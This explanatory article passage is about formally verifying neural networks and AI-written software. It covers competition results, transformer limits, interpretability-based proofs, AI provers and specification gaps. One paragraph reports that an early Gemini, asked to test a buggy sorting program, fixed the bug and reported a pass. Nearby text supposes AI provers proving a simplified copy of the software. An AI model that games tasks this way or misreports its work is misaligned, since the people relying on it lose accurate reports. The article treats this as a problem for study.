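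The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 of these and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Each tool had about two minutes per collision-avoidance problem, though some of these problems originally took days.

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are still hard to verify. The two in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. Their designers had made them small for this reason. Large language models are far bigger, with many billions of parameters.

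Even with exact specifications and much smaller networks, verifiers often run out of time. One group trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make them provably robust, then gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 60,000 properties to check, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It ran out of time on 2,994. One network classified 83.5 per cent of images correctly, but the verifier could guarantee a correct answer under very small changes to the image for only 66.0 per cent. Another network, tested with changes four times as large, classified 57.2 per cent correctly, and the verifier could guarantee a correct answer for 35.5 per cent.

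Another set of problems shows why no verifier is likely to be fast on every network. Each problem uses a network built from a logical puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. The network can produce a certain output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could quickly verify any network could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

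The tools' answers also fall short of formal proofs, because each tool is a large program that usually outputs an answer without steps that a small checker could test. The winner gave one wrong answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94, counting cases in which a tool reported a counterexample without supplying a valid one. There may be more mistakes, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and discover that a claimed proof is wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample. One wrong answer in about 3,000 is a good result for software research but far above the failure rates of aviation. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs.

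A property proved for a network can also be false of the program that runs on real hardware. Many verifiers treat the network's calculations as exact, but the running program rounds the result of each one. Rounding is most likely to make the property false when the network's output is very close to the limit the property sets.

### How far these properties are from friendliness

One set of problems concerns chatbots. In some, a small network must recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and in others, when a user is asking for medical advice. A separate language model first turns the user's sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point. The designers reworded each example sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points. The task is to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

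A filter like this could be useful, but the theorem covers only a network with about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produces the numbers. A new rewording may fall outside the box. Even a perfect filter only recognises the question, so the chatbot could still give a harmful or dishonest answer.

Some other problems are closer in form to a proof that an AI stays safe. In these, a network has learned to mark which states of a simple controlled machine are safe. The tool must prove that every marked state obeys the safety rule and that the machine can never leave the marked region. These are two of the conditions for an inductive invariant, and they must hold for every possible state. However, each state consists of at most six numbers, the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters, and the designers supply a mathematical model of the machine. For an AI that deals with people,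 nobody has a comparable model or an agreed definition of the safe region.

Understanding how a network works might make proofs about it much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to pick out the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. The most obvious proof method is to run the model on every possible list, but even four numbers with 64 possible values each make 64⁴ lists, about 17 million. A shorter proof covers many lists at once by using an explanation of how the model finds the largest number.

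Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model, and a more accurate explanation gave a tighter limit. The main obstacle was that trained weights contain small errors with no apparent pattern. The proofs had to allow for the worst case of each error, and these allowances added up, as slack does in bound propagation. Later work has applied the approach to other small networks, including some that do simple arithmetic, but not to anything like a modern language model.

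### What AI provers have changed

Finding a proof used to be the most expensive part of verification, and AI has sharply reduced that cost. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is about 100 years of work for a single agent, so the proof was quick but may still have been expensive. People still have to read the formal statement to see exactly what the agents proved. For example, the theorem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

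A month later OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, and about 45 per cent of them came with code that a computer could check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. A checker catches this kind of mistake if the formal statement matches the written one, but the two did not always match.

For software, the clearest evidence is Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries and the verified translation of zlib. AI also helps to build verification tools. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition for neural networks, solved 3,108 problems and gave no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. But Vibecheck itself is not verified, so people have to trust code that an AI wrote.

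### Whether specification is now the main obstacle

If proofs become easy to produce, people will mostly need to check that AI systems are proving the right statements. That is already difficult in mathematics. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) examined five collections of formal problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Some statements left out a necessary condition or included only half of the original problem. Others used subtraction on natural numbers, which in Lean gives 0 for 3 − 5. A few had contradictory assumptions, from which a prover could derive any conclusion.

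An AI may also change the task to make it easier. The specialists in formal methods gave an early version of Google's Gemini a sorting program with a deliberate bug and asked it to write a test. Gemini fixed the bug, tested the fixed program and reported that it had passed. An AI prover could prove a theorem about a simplified copy of the software and leave the bug in the real software. The specialists see helping people to state and check what they want as one of the main tasks ahead.

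However, a weak specification can still provide a lot of security. Chlipala gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points. Engineers could prove that it returns the shortest route, some route between the points, or merely a list of places on the map. Even the weakest of these proofs would rule out a buffer overflow that lets an attacker overwrite memory and take control, because the attacker could then make the program return anything.

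Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI has made this approach urgent. It reports that Mozilla used AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in the Firefox browser in a month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use similar models and need to find only one bug. Galois, which works on formal verification and so has an interest in promoting it, wants AI to prove that critical parts of software, such as access controls, are free of whole classes of bugs. Engineers already know fairly well how to specify these parts.

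A weak specification can still miss an attack. Chlipala gives the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that extract secrets by measuring how long a processor takes, which a theorem that leaves out time does not cover. Friendliness is even harder to guarantee. A weak theorem can rule out a hijacked program because the hijacker could make the program violate it. But an AI with harmful goals could satisfy the theorem by returning the shortest route every time and still do harm in a way the theorem does not cover.

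For trained networks, finding a proof can be an obstacle as well as specifying the property. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on the 2,994 properties it could not settle, though all were stated exactly. Better AI provers may settle many of them, but some true properties may have no short proof, or their proofs may depend on an explanation of the network that nobody has found.

Developers can avoid part of this difficulty by verifying the programs a model writes instead of the model itself, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. This is much more practical with current tools, but the model could still have harmful goals.
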